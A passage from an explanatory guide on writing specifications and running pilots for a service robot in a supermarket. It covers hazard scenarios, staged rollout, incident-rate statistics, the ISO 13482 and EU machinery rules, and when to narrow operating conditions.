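The robot finds the bin full and messages the shift leader, who changes the bag in three minutes. It can't look for another bin outside because the operating conditions keep it indoors. This works, but if the bin fills four times a day, changing bags takes 12 of the 18 minutes set aside for everything except routine care. A second bin would be a cheap fix.

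If the shift leader doesn't answer, the draft allows the robot to do anything that someone can undo. That includes putting a bag of rubbish on the floor, where a customer could trip over it before anyone moves it. The shop should add that the robot keeps the rubbish on board and waits in a bay.

#### A child

Suppose a child runs out from the end of an aisle at two metres a second, straight towards the robot, and the robot first detects the child a metre away. The robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by one metre a second every second. If it was driving at its top speed of 0.5 metres a second, it is still moving at about 0.4 metres a second when they collide. If it was driving at 0.2 metres a second, it has slowed to about 0.04 metres a second.

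The braking rule is therefore not enough where shelves hide people from the sensors. The shop should limit the robot to 0.2 metres a second at the ends of aisles. A child can still run into a stationary robot, so the robot should also have a soft front.

Another child may block the robot for fun. The draft has the robot turn back after 30 seconds but doesn't specify what it should say before then. In Osaka, repeated polite requests may have been part of the fun, so this robot should probably speak once and then clean elsewhere.

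#### A closed aisle

A stock cage blocks aisle 4. Under the draft, cages can stay for 20 minutes, but the robot messages the shift leader after five. These two entries conflict, and with six cages a morning, the shift leader would get six pointless messages. The robot should clean other aisles and send a message only if the cage is still there after 20 minutes.

Broken glass is a harder case, because the draft rules it out as an operating condition but the robot has no information about the glass until it gets there. If an employee closes the aisle with tape at waist height, a low sensor may detect only the open floor beneath it. The shop could let staff close an aisle on their handsets and require the robot to treat tape as a wall. Staff will sometimes forget to use the handset, so the trial should include a taped aisle that nobody has reported.

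### The pilot and its log

The three cases led to at least six amendments without any accidents in the shop, and a pilot should lead to more. Krentsel and colleagues describe a cautious way to release software in stages. The new version first runs in simulation, then alongside the real service without affecting anyone, then for a small group of users, and finally for everybody. In the supermarket, the robot could spend its first days pointing out what it would throw away while a person does the cleaning. If it points at a customer's shopping bag, no harm results. It could then work in two aisles, and later in all eight.

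Each entry in the pilot's log needs the time and place, what happened, how many minutes it took and any workaround people used. Workarounds are easy to miss because the work still gets done. Suppose the shelf stackers start blocking aisle 6 with a cage at ten every morning to keep the robot out while they kneel at the bottom shelves. Recording this would show that the specification lacks a requirement to stay away from people restocking, and that closing the aisle to the robot during restocking is one way to meet it.

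A manager who only forbids the cage would lose that information. But some workarounds come from habit, and then changing the robot achieves little. It helps to ask the stackers what would go wrong without the cage. If they say the robot makes them get up every few minutes, that is a problem the shop can measure. If they can't think of anything, the manager could ask them to leave the cage out for a week and see whether any problems arise.

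Staff must also be able to report problems to someone other than the person who brought the robot in. In Odense, a postal worker's complaints about her scooter never reached the manager who could solve the problem.

For revising a system after a failure, Krentsel and colleagues list five steps, which would work like this for aisle 6:

1. Keep the evidence, here the log entries and the robot's record of its route.
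2. Decide what has to change. The robot met its requirements, so the requirements are at fault.
3. Amend them: "Stay out of any aisle where someone is restocking."
4. Test the robot again, with a colleague kneeling at a shelf.
5. Bring the change in gradually, with conditions for stopping and a way back to the old version.

They also recommend keeping some test cases out of development, since developers can tune a system to pass any test they have seen. A colleague from another branch could set up a few situations that are new to both the maker and the robot.

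The Sønderborg hospital skipped the pilot, and its robots still had some of the same problems four years later.

### What a trial can prove

A pilot is a good way to measure everyday nuisances. If the staff time spent on the robot typically varies by about ten minutes from day to day, eight weeks of records should give the average to within roughly three minutes. Rare incidents are much harder to measure.

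Suppose each task has a chance *p* of causing an incident, independently of the others. The chance of getting through *n* tasks without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

AgiBot's six robots completed 1,730 tasks during their day in the Shanghai shop. Even if none had gone wrong, the upper bound on the incident rate would be 3/1,730, or about one incident in 577 tasks. At that workload, there could be up to three incidents a day.

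A single day without incidents can't rule out an average of three a day, whether the robots did 100 tasks or 10,000. Counting hundreds of greetings as tasks makes the incident rate per task look better, but doesn't help the shop predict how often it will have trouble.

A shop can work backwards from the risk it is willing to accept to the length of trial it needs. The car standard separates the acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour, from the validation target, the test result that would support it. If the supermarket will accept one collision with a customer a month, it needs a trial of about three months with no collisions. Its eight-week trial, if free of collisions, can only support a limit of about 1.6 a month. If one collision occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the limit rises to 2.5 a month. Ten branches could collect the same 90 days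 of testing in nine days, but they would need ten robots.

All of this assumes that the tasks are independent, which is doubtful in one shop on one day. The Shanghai robots shared the same floor, lighting, stock and weather, and presumably ran much the same software. Even if every robot slips on wet tiles, all 1,730 tasks could succeed on a dry day. It may be more realistic to treat each day as a single test. One good day then shows, with 95% confidence, only that at most 95% of days are bad.

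If it rains on one day in five, a trial needs 14 randomly chosen days to have a 95% chance of including a rainy one. The shop could instead mop the entrance and send the robot across the wet floor. Testing a known condition deliberately is much quicker than waiting for it to occur, and a longer trial is useful mainly for finding conditions that nobody has thought of.

Amendments during the trial make the count harder to interpret. If the maker changes the braking software in week five, the first four weeks are weaker evidence of how often the robot will collide with things afterwards. A shop that changes something every week may end up with a better robot but little evidence that it is safe, so it should make no changes during the last part of the trial.

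### What the safety rules ask of the maker

The current international standard for this kind of robot is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices* (February 2014). It requires the maker to identify hazards from the robot's design, its intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The maker must pay particular attention to wrong decisions by the robot, people with different knowledge and physical abilities, unexpected floor surfaces, and people who move unexpectedly, for example by jumping in front of the robot. Toddlers and loose bricks would both fit that list, although Knightscope's security robots were probably outside the standard's scope.

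The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers "personal care robots", which directly improve people's quality of life. Separate ISO guidance covers how to apply it to all service robots. A revision will cover both personal and professional service robots, with new clauses on cybersecurity and on sharing lifts. ISO members voted on a draft between August and November 2024. In June 2026 ISO still listed the final draft as awaiting approval, but *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, from the testing company Intertek, already refers to a 2026 edition. Buyers should check which edition a certificate refers to.

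ISO's 2024 draft excludes cleaning robots that another standard, IEC 63327, already covers, but it applies to a robot with several intended uses if one of them is within its scope. In the invented supermarket, a machine that only scrubs floors might therefore come under IEC 63327 alone, while a general-purpose robot that also fetches goods might come under both standards.

In the European Union, makers must also follow *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. They must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use when they assess a machine's risks. Most of the regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA (2025), the EU's agency for safety at work.

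According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 changed how the EU regulates AI inside machines. It was meant to avoid overlap between the machinery rules and the EU's AI Act. *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, published in Social Europe, objects that the AI Act's duties no longer apply directly to AI safety components in machinery, and that the machinery rules don't yet have equivalents.

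These rules apply mainly to makers and suppliers, and they are about harm. A robot could comply with all of them and still take up two hours of staff time a day or be blocked all afternoon by a child. The deploying organisation has to decide what the robot is for, how much staff time it may use, who rescues it and when the trial ends. It has some guidance on safety, including ISO's 2023 management standard for robot services. A US standard on the user's responsibilities for industrial mobile robots came out in September 2026, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026). It was written for factories, but a hospital with a busy basement could probably learn from it.

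### Narrowing the conditions instead of withdrawing

When a trial goes badly, an organisation can keep the robot but restrict where or when it works. The technical manager in Odense did something similar when he programmed a robot to keep away from the wall where the postal worker parked. For cars, ISO lists functional restrictions among the measures that can make a system safer.

Suppose a driverless taxi company finds that its cars sometimes drive into construction closures on freeways. It could take them off freeways the same day and keep them on city streets while engineers work on a fix. If the cars crash less often than human drivers overall, the company has a good reason not to withdraw them altogether. But an average over many ordinary miles is weak evidence of how the cars behave at a closure.

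Excluding freeways would keep the cars off the roads where mistakes happen at high speed, but they might still misread a construction closure on a city street. Banning the supermarket robot from aisle 4 after it drove through broken glass would leave seven other aisles where a jar could fall.

A restriction is worthwhile only if the remaining work justifies the robot. The supermarket's robot replaces 90 minutes of staff cleaning a day. It needs 12 minutes of routine care however little it does, and up to 18 more that depend on how much it works. If it does a fraction *f* of the planned work, it saves

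$$90f - (12 + 18f) = 72f - 12$$

minutes a day. At half the work, the saving falls from 60 minutes to 24. Below one-sixth, the robot costs more time than it saves. The hotel in Sasebo gave up its luggage robots because they couldn't reach most of the rooms.

### Whether a specification is worth the trouble

A sceptic could say that it is impossible to write a complete specification. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that autonomous systems deal with people and surroundings in ways that designers can hardly anticipate in full. Rules for humans also leave a lot open. The British Highway Code tells a driver who has overtaken to move back to the left as soon as possible but not to "cut in", and learners spend many lessons finding out what that means. Krentsel and colleagues accept that nobody can certify a specification as complete in an open setting. For a deployment as small as three robots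 in a restaurant, the owner might reasonably conclude that it's better to buy one and see what happens.

But much of the supermarket's specification is useful because the lists are incomplete. The entries on asking for help, stopping, rescue and ending the trial apply to situations that nobody foresaw. If a customer's parrot lands on the robot, the robot can still stop and message the shift leader, even though no entry mentions parrots. Narrow operating conditions also leave less to specify. Abeywickrama and colleagues note that most planned self-driving systems rely on such conditions to make their behaviour possible to specify.

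The time required is also modest for one robot. If the manager and three colleagues each spend half a day on the draft, the shop uses about 16 hours, which it recovers in 16 days if it saves an hour a day. The log takes extra time, but a few lines a day should be enough. Krentsel and colleagues would match the effort to the risk, so a robot that carries medicines warrants more effort than one that dances in a lobby.

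The objection is stronger later in a deployment, because each failure adds a rule. After two years the robot may have hundreds, some for a shop layout that no longer exists. Krentsel and colleagues compare this with the expert systems of earlier AI research, whose hand-written rules became inconsistent and expensive to maintain. They suggest giving each rule an owner, a stated scope and reasons to review it, and deleting rules that no longer apply. This is more work, and a small shop may not do it.

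A general-purpose robot makes the problem worse, because the shop can give it a new job in one sentence. Writing a full table for each job would take away much of the convenience the shop paid for. A reasonable compromise is to keep the entries on stopping, rescue and staff minutes for every job, and to write new operating conditions only when a job takes the robot somewhere new or lets it do something irreversible. A shop that leases a greeting robot by the month may need to specify only an end date and the name of the person who has to recharge it.
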